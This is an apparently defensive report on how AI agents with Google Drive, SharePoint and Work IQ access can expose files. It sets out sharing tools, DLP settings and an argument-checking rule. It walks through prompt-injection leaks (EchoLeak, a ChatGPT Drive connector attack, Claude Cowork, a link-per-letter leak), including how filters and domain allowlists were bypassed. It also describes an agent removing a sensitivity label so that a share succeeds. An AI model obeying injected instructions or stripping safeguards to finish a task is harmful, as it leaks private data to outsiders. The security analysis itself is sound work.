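4. The assistant adds the private comments, and the auditor can read them.

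| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent client | Passes, because the developer registered it as an agent |
| Scopes | Passes, because the assistant made both the folder and the questionnaire, so `drive.file` covers them |
| Tool list | Passes, because agents may copy and edit files |
| Eligibility | Passes, because the questionnaire has no restrictions |
| Approval | Unclear; Google may or may not count this as "accessing shared data" |

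The auditor now has access to a new document, although no one called a sharing tool. An injected instruction could expose more valuable material in the same way, because the assistant can read everything Maria can and could write some of it into the shared folder.

The application can prevent this by calling `get_file_permissions` on the folder before writing to it and comparing each address with the firm's own domain. If it finds auditor@example.org, it can either ask Maria whether the comments belong there or pick a private folder instead. Ordinary code can do all of this, so the check doesn't rely on the model to detect the outside address.

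Drive's `visibility` field is `PRIVATE` for any file without an organisation-wide or public link, even if the owner has shared it with individuals. The audit folder therefore counts as `PRIVATE`, and a check that reads only this field would let the comments through.

The `externalityState` field is better suited to the purpose. It shows whether a file is shared outside the organisation, owned outside it or created by an outsider. If none of these applies, the value is `NOT_EXTERNAL`. A cautious application would ask before writing unless the value is `NOT_EXTERNAL`. However, the server fills in this field only when a lookup or search requests it, and `create_file` has no option to do so. The application can instead create an empty document and look up its state before adding the text.

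### Documents that an outsider owns

The second gap is that the assistant can share information by writing it in a document that other people can already read. If a supplier owns a document and has made Maria an editor, the supplier can immediately read anything the assistant writes there. The access list doesn't change, so a check that looks only for new permission entries won't detect this.

The Drive server's narrow scopes help here because `drive.file` doesn't let the assistant edit a document that Maria has never used with it. That protection weakens if she also connects Google's server for Docs. Google tells developers to request the `documents` scope for that server, which covers editing all of a user's Google documents, including those owned by other people. The servers for Sheets and Slides have equivalent scopes. Someone who has assessed only the Drive server could easily miss this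 broader access.

An application can identify documents that outsiders own before it edits them. Drive's search tool can filter by owner and by whether someone else shared the file with the user, according to Google, and `externalityState` also covers ownership. Editing an outsider's document should require approval, just as sharing with that outsider would. The approval prompt should name the owner, since the user may recognize the title without realizing that an outsider owns the document.

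Administrators can also turn off external sharing for the organisation in Drive itself. Drive then blocks sharing with new outside recipients however the request is made, including through a browser. This setting doesn't prevent an assistant from writing in a supplier's document if staff may still open files from outside.

### Confirmation in Workspace Studio

Google takes a different approach with Workspace Studio, where users build automations called flows without writing code. A flow might watch a spreadsheet, have Google's Gemini model draft a message about each change and email the result. At first, Studio could only prepare such messages. Google announced in *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (17 August 2026) that flows could now carry out actions such as sending email, and that it had added accompanying controls.

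The first control requires user approval for steps that share data outside the organisation. Google's *Require approval for flows* gives adding content to a file as an example, so whether a step needs approval depends on who can see the result, whatever the step is called. A rule like this would cover the private comments in Maria's audit folder.

An administrator chooses from three settings for these steps:

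- "Always" makes users approve every such step.
- "Let user decide", the default, currently works exactly like "Always".
- "Never" approves the steps automatically.

Google plans to change the default setting so that users can allow a step permanently. Flows in organisations that have kept the default may then stop requiring confirmation. Administrators who want confirmation to stay compulsory should select "Always" now.

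Custom steps and connections to other companies' services have separate approval settings, and both start at "Never". This is harmless at first, because Google also turns these steps off by default. An administrator who later turns them on also has to remember to check the approval setting.

### DLP rules for flows

An organisation that wants finer control than constant confirmation can write DLP rules for Studio. Before each step of a flow runs, Google checks where the step's data comes from, what text goes into it and who will be able to see its output. A rule can block the step, require the user's approval or only record the event. If several rules apply, Google enforces the strictest.

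In one of Google's examples, a flow watches a spreadsheet labelled need-to-know. In the second step, Gemini drafts an email from a changed row that contains nothing sensitive. In the third step, the flow sends the email to a group that includes an outsider.

| Block the step if | What happens |
|---|---|
| the text going into it is sensitive | The email is sent |
| its sources or the text going into it are sensitive | The flow stops before Gemini drafts the email |
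| the text going into it is sensitive, or an outsider will receive the output | The flow stops before sending |

Checking the text alone is the most permissive rule, and it depends on Google's detectors recognising sensitive content after Gemini has rewritten it. Checking the sources is safer but blocks a lot of harmless work. Google notes that a flow that takes only the sender's address from a confidential email would violate this rule. The third rule seems the best of these for preventing leaks, because it allows internal work and stops the flow at the point where data would leave.

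Google lists several limits that weaken all three. Text that Gemini writes from a labelled file doesn't inherit the label. DLP for Studio doesn't scan sources that Gemini finds by itself during a step. Gemini could therefore find a need-to-know file, summarise it and pass on the summary without a label.

A separate set of rules, DLP for Gemini, covers this case by keeping Gemini from reading the file. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) gives the example of files labelled "Financial". If an injected instruction makes Gemini search for them, the rule prevents it from retrieving them. An organisation that relies on labels needs both sets of rules. Administrators can also turn off Gemini's ability to search Workspace from within a flow.

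Even Google has trouble identifying outside recipients. It warns that DLP for Studio might not recognise a Drive file as external when a flow shares it with a group that has outside members. DLP for Studio also doesn't scan files that outsiders own, or the content of files that a message only links to. Smaller firms may not have DLP rules at all, because Google includes them only in certain editions, though the approval settings are available even in Business Starter.

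### Separate identities and suspension

Each new flow also gets its own OAuth client. Quinney, a product manager at Google, explains that a flow receives only the scopes its task needs, so a flow that sends email has no access to Drive. An attacker who takes over that flow with an injected instruction can reach the owner's mail but not her files.

Google's instructions for administrators seem to contradict this. According to them, a new flow by default has the same data access as its creator, and can read, modify and share files on that person's behalf. Both can be true if the scopes limit which services a flow can use, but not which files it can reach within a service. In that case, a flow that needs Drive to update one spreadsheet may have access to every file its owner can open.

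The separate identity is more clearly useful for tracing what happened. When a flow edits a file, the audit log records the flow's identifier along with its owner. This solves part of the problem Drive has with browser agents, whose clicks look like the user's own. A beta feature, on by default, also shows colleagues the flow's name on its actions, so they can tell that an automation made a change.

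An administrator who spots a problem in the log can go from there to a page for suspending flows. Suspending a flow cuts off its access to Google data and stops any run in progress. Revoking a single scope, such as access to Drive, lets the rest of the flow continue, although it may fail. Neither measure is described as removing permission entries the flow has already created, so someone has to find those in the log and delete them.

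The separate identity, extra audit log detail and suspension page introduced in August apply only to flows that users created after the rollout, and Google limits the page to new flows by selected testers. Existing flows continue to run as before. An organisation that had used Studio since its launch could find the page empty while dozens of flows were still running. The owners would have to rebuild those flows before the organisation could suspend them individually.

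## How Microsoft's SharePoint server lets agents share files

Microsoft gives agents a tool for sharing files, which Google does not. Its Work IQ services let agents read and change an organisation's Microsoft 365 data, such as mail, calendars and files. One Work IQ server covers SharePoint, where teams keep documents on shared sites, and another covers OneDrive, where people keep their own. If Maria's firm stored the budget in SharePoint, her assistant could share it with the auditor itself with one call to `shareFileOrFolder`.

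### The arguments of shareFileOrFolder

Microsoft's *Work IQ SharePoint reference (preview)* gives the tool six arguments:

| Argument | Required? | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| `documentLibraryId` | yes | The document library (a store of files on a site) that holds the item |
| `fileOrFolderId` | yes | The file or folder to share |
| `recipientEmails` | yes | One or more email addresses |
| `roles` | yes | `read` or `write`; `write` includes reading |
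| `message` | no | Text for the invitation email; a stock sentence by default |
| `sendInvitation` | no | Whether to send the invitation; true by default |

The two identifiers mean nothing to a person. If an application shows Maria the raw call, she can't tell which item she is about to share, or whether it's a folder, in which case sharing it would expose everything inside. The application should first look up the item's name and type and show her those.

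As in Drive, no argument shows whether a recipient is outside the firm, so another layer has to check the addresses against the firm's directory.

The optional message leaves the organisation along with the invitation. An agent could use it to quote figures from a different file, which a check on the shared file alone would miss. If the optional `sendInvitation` argument is set to false, the recipient gets access but no email, so a stranger given access to the budget by mistake wouldn't write back to point out the error.

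The reference lists no tool for creating a public link, so the agent has to give an address for every recipient. It also lists no tool for removing someone's access or for listing the people who have it. If Maria's assistant picks the wrong auditor from her contacts, she has to undo the sharing by hand. Agents using Google's Drive server, by contrast, can look up permission entries but can't add any.

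When the assistant receives a sharing link, it can look up the file's details only if Maria already has explicit access, and the lookup doesn't redeem the link for her. A link in a stranger's email therefore can't quietly add a file to those she can open.

The reference describes no confirmation step for sharing, so whether Maria sees a prompt depends on the application. The walkthroughs in Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)* include different approval steps. A developer testing an agent in Foundry, a platform for programmers, approves each tool call. In Copilot Studio, which requires little or no code, the developer allows the connection to the mail server, and the agent then sends an email.

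### External-sharing settings

According to an earlier edition of Microsoft's reference, all of the server's operations go through Microsoft Graph, the interface that ordinary programs use for Microsoft 365 data. SharePoint should therefore apply the same sharing rules to the assistant's invitation as to one Maria sends herself.

The main rule is the external-sharing level, which an administrator sets for the whole organisation and can tighten for a single site. SharePoint has four levels. "Anyone" permits public links. "New and existing guests" permits sharing with outsiders who sign in or enter a code sent to their email address. "Existing guests" permits sharing only with outsiders already in the organisation's directory, and "Only people in your organization" turns external sharing off.

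Administrators can also limit sharing to allowed domains or block specific ones, and can make guests' access expire after a set number of days. The default link type is the kind of link the Share window offers first. Administrators set it on the Sharing page of the SharePoint admin centre, according to Microsoft's *Manage Loop components in SharePoint*.

Suppose the assistant invites auditor@example.org to read the budget:

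| Setting | What happens to the invitation |
|---|---|
| Level: Anyone | It goes through, but only the auditor gets access |
| Level: New and existing guests | It goes through, and the auditor has to prove who he is |
| Level: Existing guests | It goes through only if he is already in the directory |
| Level: Only people in your organization | It fails |
| Allowed domains without example.org | It fails |
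| Blocked domains without example.org | It goes through if the level permits it |
| Guest expiry of 30 days | It goes through, and his access lapses unless someone extends it |
| Default link type | No effect, because the call names a recipient |

Domain allowlists and blocklists differ most in how they treat unfamiliar addresses. An attacker can register a new domain in minutes, and an allowlist will block sharing with it even though no blocklist contains it. However, an allowlist also requires a request to the administrator whenever the firm takes on a new supplier.

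"New and existing guests" looks like the best level for most organisations because it blocks public links but allows invitations to named outsiders. An administrator can also set a stricter level for sites that hold sensitive files and leave the organisation's level at "Anyone", so that staff can still use public links on other sites.

As in Drive, the settings apply in the same way whether Maria or a malicious document prompted the invitation.

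### Removing a sensitivity label

Many organisations also restrict access based on the file itself. In Microsoft Purview, the company's compliance product, an administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps outsiders from opening any SharePoint file labelled Confidential. If the budget has that label, the auditor can't open it, even if the sharing settings allow his invitation.

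The SharePoint server also has a tool for changing labels, `setSensitivityLabelOnFile`. It takes the library, the file and the identifier of the new label, and an empty identifier removes the label. If an agent may use both this tool and `shareFileOrFolder`, it can remove the label guarding a file and then share the file.

This can happen without an attacker. Suppose Maria tells her assistant to make sure the auditor can read the budget by noon. The assistant shares the file, finds that the label blocks access, and removes the label. Both calls succeed because Maria is allowed to make both changes herself.

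Purview can require people to justify lowering or removing a label, which makes them stop and think and leaves a reason on record. The server's tool takes the justification in a `justificationText` argument, which defaults to "Changed by MCPServer". If the agent hasn't supplied its own text, an investigator can search for that phrase, but it doesn't explain why the label changed.

The tool also makes the problem slightly worse by setting `assignmentMethod` to `privileged` unless the agent chooses another value. In Microsoft's labelling system, that value normally marks a label that a person chose by hand, and automatic labelling generally leaves such labels alone. An agent's mistaken label could therefore stay in place when automatic labelling might otherwise have corrected it.

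Some labels also encrypt the file, and a user then needs particular rights over it to remove the label. An assistant working for someone who can only read the budget therefore can't remove its label, but Maria's assistant normally can, because she wrote the file and normally has full control over it.

The most direct fix is to take the label tool away from agents that can share files. According to StackOne, an integration vendor, Microsoft's connector policies for Copilot Studio became generally available on 4 June 2026 and let administrators disable individual actions. An administrator could use them to disable `setSensitivityLabelOnFile` and leave the rest of the server working. The policies wouldn't cover an agent that connects from outside Copilot Studio, such as Claude Code.

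If an agent needs to label files, it could have permission to raise a label but never to lower or remove one. Enforcing this requires checking the arguments of each call, because the same tool raises, lowers and removes labels.

Neither fix stops an agent from reading the labelled budget and writing its figures into a new file with no label. A DLP rule that searches for the sensitive content may catch the copy, though it works better for bank account numbers than for a budget's ordinary figures. Turning off external sharing for the site protects the original whatever its label, but not a copy that the agent saves on another site.

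### From named tools to ten generic ones

A rule that blocks `shareFileOrFolder` by name doesn't cover every sharing tool in Work IQ. The SharePoint server has a separate tool, `sendInviteForList`, for sharing lists, which are tables of records that can hold as much confidential data as a spreadsheet. The OneDrive server's sharing tool has a different name, `shareFileOrFolderInMyOnedrive`, according to Microsoft.

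The tool names also change. An earlier edition of the SharePoint reference listed `moveSmallFile`, which could move a file only within its own library. The later edition instead lists `moveFileOrFolder`, which can also move folders and move items between libraries. If an administrator had blocked the old name, the block would not have covered the new, more powerful tool. Microsoft warns developers not to depend on fixed tool names.

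Microsoft's 2 June announcement, *Work IQ* (2026), introduced a redesigned server that replaces hundreds of operations with ten generic tools. Each tool is an action, such as `fetch`, `create_entity`, `update_entity` or `do_action`, and a path identifies what to read or change. To send an email, for example, an agent calls `do_action` with the path `/me/sendMail`.

This helps the agent because descriptions of hundreds of tools take up space in the model's input, and a model has more trouble choosing among so many. With the generic server, the agent can look up the available paths and the request format when it needs them.

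For anyone writing rules, the tool name now carries very little information. *workiq*, a set of instructions that Microsoft supplies to agents using the server, gives these formats for two requests about one file:

| Request | Tool | Path | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the budget | `update_entity` | `/drives/{driveId}/items/{itemId}` | `{"name": "Budget final.xlsx"}` |
| Move it to another folder | `update_entity` | `/drives/{driveId}/items/{itemId}` | `{"parentReference": {"id": "{folderId}"}}` |

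Both requests use the same tool and path. The first changes only the budget's title, but the second gives the auditor access to the budget if he can read the new folder. A rule has to check the request body to tell them apart.

Agents could also, in principle, share files through the new server. Graph has an `invite` action, which corresponds to the old sharing tool, and a `createLink` action, which can create public links. The old server had no tool for `createLink`, so agents couldn't use it to create public links. On the new server, `do_action` could call it unless a policy prevents this.

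Microsoft's announcement describes a policy engine that checks every request against rules written in Rego, a language for access policies. The rules can use the path, the method, the user's identity and the content of the data. Google's Drive server relies more on a short list of tools, whereas Microsoft's rules allow much finer distinctions. Microsoft calls this principle "policy over scopes" because there are only four OAuth permissions, all of them broad, and the rules set the detailed limits.

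How much this protects an organisation depends on its policy. Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP tool reference (preview)* lists three path prefixes that agents may use by default: `/me/`, `/users/` and `/sites/`. It also lists two path segments that the server blocks, which concern sign-in methods and application identities. Maria's files are under the permitted prefixes, so the list doesn't distinguish between reading and sharing them.

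A more important default is that Work IQ blocks all changes until an administrator enables the supported ones, according to documentation from TrueFoundry, a company that sells a gateway between agents and their tools. If this is right, an agent using a new installation can read the budget but can't share, move or relabel it. The account is second-hand, but it fits Microsoft's description of a policy that each organisation configures. This default would make the generic server safer than the older one when first installed.

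The server also slows bulk reading. A request for a collection returns 25 items by default, which the agent can raise to 100, and the server blocks the usual parameters for skipping to later pages.

Microsoft's instructions to agents are a weaker protection, because they work only if the model follows them. Microsoft tells the agent to summarise any change and get the user's confirmation before making it, since writes take effect immediately. It also describes stopping to ask whether the user wants anything else as a common failure, and tells the agent to "finish it". A careful model can reconcile these instructions, but an organisation shouldn't depend on the model to do so.

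### A rule that reads the arguments

The following rule bars public links, requires approval for outside recipients and lets the agent share with colleagues freely:

```
for each call to the Work IQ server:

    if tool is fetch, call_function, search_paths,
               get_schema or list_agents:
        allow
    if tool is ask and the call names no other agent:
        allow

    path   = the call's path, decoded, without its query
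    action = the last part of path, in lower case
    body   = jsonBody, parsed from text if necessary
             (empty if the call has none)
    if path or body cannot be parsed:
        refuse

    if tool is do_action and action is "createlink":
        if body.scope is "organization" or "users":
            ask the user
        else:
            refuse

    if tool is do_action and action is "invite":
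        if the directory confirms that every recipient is staff:
            allow
        else:
            ask the user, showing the file, the recipients,
            the role and the message

    if tool is update_entity, path leads to a file,
       and body contains only "name":
        allow

    otherwise:
        ask the user
```

The parsing step is necessary because the same request can take several forms. Microsoft's tool reference requires the request body to be a string, while its instructions to agents allow either a string or a structured object. A rule that expects an object could fail to find `scope` inside a string and let the call through.

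The rule blocks link requests that don't specify a scope, because Graph may apply the organisation's default link type to them. That default had no effect in the invitation example, but here a default of "Anyone" could create a public link the agent didn't explicitly request.

The directory check has to cover every member of a group and distinguish staff from guests. The auditor may well have a guest account from last year's audit, so finding his address in the directory doesn't show that he is on staff.

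The `ask` tool passes a question to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, or to another agent if the call specifies one. That agent may have its own tools that this rule doesn't cover, so the user has to approve the handover.

The last line covers whatever the rule's author didn't foresee, including the move into the auditor's folder, a change of label, an email with the budget attached and new tools. Microsoft wrote that the number of tools would stay at ten, but its instructions to agents already describe an eleventh, `fetch_blob`, for downloading file contents. Under this rule, a download would need approval until somebody decided how to treat it. A rule that allowed every unrecognised call would need an update before each new tool or path appeared.

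Work IQ's policy engine has the information needed for the refusals, but Microsoft describes it as allowing or denying requests and doesn't mention it prompting the user. The approval steps would therefore have to run in the agent's application or in a gateway, which would look up the recipients in the directory.

### Approval, blocking and audit in Agent 365

Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's agents, controls access mainly at the level of whole servers. According to Microsoft, each server corresponds to one permission, which an administrator must grant before an agent can use the server. An administrator can also use the Microsoft 365 admin centre to block a server for all users and agents.

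Microsoft advises judging each server by the data it reaches, the actions it offers and the damage an agent could do with them. Its *Activate Approved MCP Servers and Manage Tool Access* gives the example of a scheduling agent, which should get the calendar server but not the mail or SharePoint servers. The advice is sound, and following it limits what an attacker gains by taking over any one agent.

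However, the SharePoint permission covers everything from searching for a file to sharing it or removing its label. If Maria's assistant needs only to read files, an administrator who has just Agent 365's server controls must either grant it more access than it needs or block the server. TrueFoundry's gateway can hide individual tools, but only from agents that connect through it. To make an agent read-only, TrueFoundry suggests hiding the generic server's four write tools.

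Organisations can also register servers of their own, in a preview that Microsoft describes as follows:

1. A developer submits the server's address, its sign-in method and a list of its tools.
2. An administrator reviews the request and approves or rejects it.
3. On approval, the administrator consents to the permissions the server needs, and agents can then use it.
4. Calls pass through a Microsoft gateway, which enforces any later block while agents are running.

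The administrator reviews a declaration of what the tools do. The server may run on someone else's computer, and its operator could change what `search_docs` does without changing the tool's name. The review therefore works best for servers whose code the organisation controls.

Security staff can audit the tool calls by searching them in Defender, Microsoft's security product. The records include the tool, the parameters and the outcome, so a search could find every call to `shareFileOrFolder` with a recipient outside the firm's domain. For the generic server, the search would have to examine paths and bodies, as the rule does.

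An alert based on these records would arrive after the auditor gained access. Someone who responds quickly may be able to remove his permission entry before he opens the file, but they would have to do it in SharePoint itself, because the agent's server has no tool for it.

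## Documents that made assistants leak other files

Google's and Microsoft's servers for agents limit who can access a stored file. An attacker may not need that access, because an assistant that can read the file can send its contents elsewhere. Security researchers demonstrated this against Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT in 2025, and against Claude Cowork in January 2026. Each time, a prompt injection in an outside document or email made the assistant send private material to a web address.

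### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question by searching their mailbox, OneDrive, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, then adding whatever looks relevant to the model's input. Outsiders can't use an organisation's Copilot, but they can email its staff, and Copilot may retrieve those emails along with internal files.

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found that a single email could make Copilot leak data, a flaw it named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. An employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with other material. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put sensitive text from its input into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image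 automatically, which sent the text to the attacker.

Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link. The employee did have to use Copilot, but only in the normal way.

Microsoft had three protections against such leaks. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a content security policy limited the domains from which the browser could load images. The classifier missed the instructions in the email, and the filter missed one way of writing a link. The policy allowed a Microsoft domain whose service would fetch outside addresses, so the data left through that domain. As far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting could have prevented this.

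Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public on 11 June, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft scored its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US standards institute NIST scored it 7.5 (high), according to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high, but Microsoft also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk of altered data, which raised its score.

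Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that recent changes to Copilot include stripping incoming outside content of embedded images and the type of link involved. They relied on public reports, so they may have missed other changes.

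### ChatGPT's connector for Google Drive

ChatGPT's connectors let it search a user's accounts on other services. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack that the security company Zenity demonstrated with the Google Drive connector. A user uploads a document from an untrusted source and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes ChatGPT search the user's Drive for API keys, the secret codes programs use to sign in to services. ChatGPT then leaks the keys by putting them in the address of an image, as in EchoLeak. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) dates the demonstration to 6 August 2025.

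TechSpot reported that an attacker could share the document through Google Drive, with "no clicks required", but in Zenity's own account, the user uploads the file. The difference affects the choice of safeguard, because a rule that distrusts Drive files owned by outsiders wouldn't cover a file that a user saved from an email and uploaded.

OpenAI already checked whether image addresses were safe before loading them, and the check rejected the researchers' first address. It accepted an image on Azure Blob Storage, a Microsoft file storage service that lets customers log requests for their files. The researchers' log then recorded the keys. Zenity's report gives no severity score and doesn't mention a later fix by OpenAI.

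### Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Cowork works on a folder the user chooses and runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The virtual machine could contact only domains on an allowlist.

Two days after the release, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In its test, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files and uploaded a document like those people find on online forums. Hidden instructions in the document made Cowork upload a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The allowlist permitted the upload because Cowork needs Anthropic's API, which accepts files from any customer with a key. Cowork never asked the user for approval. The main test used Claude Haiku, but Claude Opus 4.5, which is more resistant to injection, also leaked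 customer records in a separate test.

Anthropic knew about the weakness before Cowork launched but had not fixed it. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude's earlier tool for running code and reported it on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later, it confirmed that such reports were in scope and that it shouldn't have closed this one, according to Rehberger's account, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*.

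Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reports that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine by 16 January. The article calls the flaw critical but gives no numerical score. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* later explained the repair. A proxy, a program that network traffic must pass through, now accepts requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. Rehberger had proposed much the same remedy in October, suggesting that Claude be limited to the signed-in user's account.

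### A web address as the outside recipient

| | EchoLeak | ChatGPT connector | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the instructions | Email from an outsider | Document the user uploaded | Document the user uploaded |
| What the assistant could read | Mail, files and chats it retrieved | The connected Drive | The chosen folder |
| Where the data went | Attacker's web server, through a Microsoft service | Attacker's space on Azure | Attacker's Anthropic account |
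| What the user did | Asked a question | Asked for a summary | Asked for an analysis of the files |
| New permission entries | None | None | None |

None of these leaks changed who had access to a file. Copilot and ChatGPT read files their users could already open, then sent text from them by a route other than file sharing. The property files in the Cowork test were in a folder on the user's own computer. A guard that checked every new permission entry, or every call to `shareFileOrFolder`, would have missed all of these leaks.

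The leaked data went to a web address. An address can contain almost any text after the domain name, and the server receives that text when a browser requests the page or image. Loading an image can therefore send data, although most people would think of it as reading. Letting an agent fetch any web page without asking also lets it send data to strangers.

The same problem can defeat a rule that restricts email recipients. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that in May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a different product from Anthropic's Cowork, could email the user's own inbox without approval. Although the user was the only recipient, these emails could contain external images that leaked data when the user opened the messages.

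The leaked data could include OneDrive's pre-authenticated download links, which would let an attacker download the files themselves without signing in. Leaking such a link is close to sharing the file, but a rule that checked only for outside email addresses would have missed it.

### Why allowlists of domains fail

Anthropic writes that it now regards each domain on its allowlist as a "capability grant", because the agent can use every function available there. It used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. When Anthropic permitted its own API so that Cowork could reach its model, it also permitted uploads to any Anthropic account.

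Storage services have this problem more than most, because a domain identifies the company that runs the service and often says nothing about which customer will receive the data. The link Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks*, collects several other cases in which a permitted domain was the way out:

| Permitted domain | How data could leave | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs | The same domain hosts Google Forms, which can store submitted text for any form's owner | Superhuman's email assistant |
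| A service for inspecting web requests | Anyone can create an address there and read what arrives | Google's Antigravity coding tool |
| A domain Salesforce no longer owned | Researchers registered it themselves | Salesforce's Agentforce |

Superhuman issued a fix, and Salesforce corrected its list and restricted the links its agent could produce. The domain in the Salesforce case was presumably harmless when somebody added it to the list, so an organisation has to recheck its list from time to time, including whether each domain still belongs to the same company.

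A URL allowlist can also fail when a permitted service forwards requests to an address that isn't on the list, as a Microsoft service did in EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral rate allowlists as a measure that would have stopped EchoLeak, but that could be true only if the list left out the Microsoft service. They based their ratings on reasoning about public reports and ran no experiments, so the ratings are a guide to what to test.

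A narrower list sometimes helps. SharePoint gives each customer a separate subdomain, so Maria's firm could permit its own and block the rest. Microsoft's policy for Copilot permitted all SharePoint subdomains, and Aim Labs found an earlier version of EchoLeak that used the attacker's own SharePoint site. That version was less practical because the victim had to accept an invitation to the site.

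Subdomains don't help when every customer uses the same one, as with Anthropic's API. The guard then has to check the account.

### Repairs to the way out

The simplest fix for the first two cases is to stop the application from automatically loading external images. Microsoft (2025) calls this a deterministic defence, meaning it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whereas a classifier only makes the attack less likely to succeed. Microsoft blocked image leaks this way after Rehberger reported one, and took similar steps against some untrusted links. Users lose little, since few need an assistant's answer to include a picture from an unknown website.

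An application that needs outside images can load them through a proxy that accepts only signed addresses. The application signs the address of each image it has approved, using a key that the model doesn't have. If the model adds private text to the address, the signature no longer matches and the proxy rejects the request.

Neither measure would have stopped the Cowork leak, because Cowork sent the file with code, without using an image. A guard against that has to tie the destination to an account, as Anthropic's proxy does. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer.

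The proxy covers only traffic to Anthropic's own API. Rehberger had warned in October that other domains on the list might allow similar attacks, and the list then included GitHub, where people store and publish code. *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026) reports that Cowork also browses the web with the user's signed-in accounts. An organisation has to check each of these routes separately.

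In ordinary chat, Anthropic also stops Claude from fetching addresses it has composed itself, so an injected instruction can't simply make Claude add private text to an address. Until July 2026, however, Claude's tool for fetching pages could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Researcher Ayush Paul showed that a page with 26 links, one for each letter, let Claude leak a name to the website's owner by following one link per letter, without composing any addresses. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way before Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

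A broader fix is to restrict external sending once the assistant has read untrusted content. When an outsider's email or document enters the model's input, the application, rather than the model, marks the session. It then blocks external images, uploads and messages, or asks the user about each one. These restrictions last until the session ends because the application can't tell whether the text has influenced the model.

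This rule would have stopped all three leaks if the application counted uploaded documents as untrusted. It would also interrupt much harmless work. A looser rule blocks sending only if the session contains both untrusted content and private data, so an agent could read a supplier's website and then fill in a public form. The looser rule makes little difference for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, because those memories are private data too. Designers can also track who may already read each piece of data, which lets the agent do more than a single mark does.

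If an injected instruction gets into the assistant's saved notes, the application may load it into a new session that has no mark. The application therefore has to store the mark with the notes.

The user can also introduce hostile text without realising it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee by email to run a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt contained instructions to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A session mark wouldn't have helped, because the application would have recorded the text as the user's own request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic could have stopped the leak.

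### Removing one of three parts

The three leaks involved the same conditions, which *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls the content may be able to obtain the data. Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent this is to remove one of them, and that the ability to communicate externally is generally the easiest to remove.

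Anthropic's figures show why he rejects defences that only make successful attacks rare. In one benchmark, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt them.

Companies have sometimes advised users to remove one of the other two parts, either access to private data or exposure to untrusted content. When Cowork launched, Anthropic told users not to give it access to sensitive local files, while also promoting it as a way to organise their desktops. The makers of Cursor, a coding tool, responded to a similar report by recommending that users connect only to servers with trusted content. Willison doubts this is practical, because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model.

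Whether the advice works depends on the task. Maria might give her assistant any of these:

| Task | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise suppliers' contracts for her | needed | needed | not needed |
| Compare prices on suppliers' websites | not needed | needed | needed |
| Send the budget to an auditor she names | needed | not needed | needed |
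| Answer the auditor's emailed questions about the budget | needed | needed | needed |

The first three tasks are easy to make safe. The assistant can summarise the contracts with no way to send anything out, and can compare prices in a session that has no access to Maria's files or memories. It can send the budget using only her instruction and the file, without reading her inbox.

The fourth task is ordinary office work, and the assistant couldn't finish it alone without all three parts. One answer is to leave the last step to Maria. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. The assistant then can't send the data itself, as long as the application doesn't load outside images while showing her the draft.

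That relies on Maria reading the draft, so approval fatigue is a risk here too. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, though most of those were probably harmless. Reviewing one email to an auditor is easier than reviewing every command an agent runs, but Microsoft still treats human confirmation as the last line of defence, after limits on what the agent can do.

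The application can also divide the task so that no step has all three parts:

1. One session reads the auditor's email, without access to Maria's files, and fills in a short form: which budget, which quarter and which cost category.
2. Maria checks the form.
3. A second session receives the form, but not the email, and drafts an answer from that part of the budget.
4. The application sends the answer only to the address that Maria has on file for the auditor.

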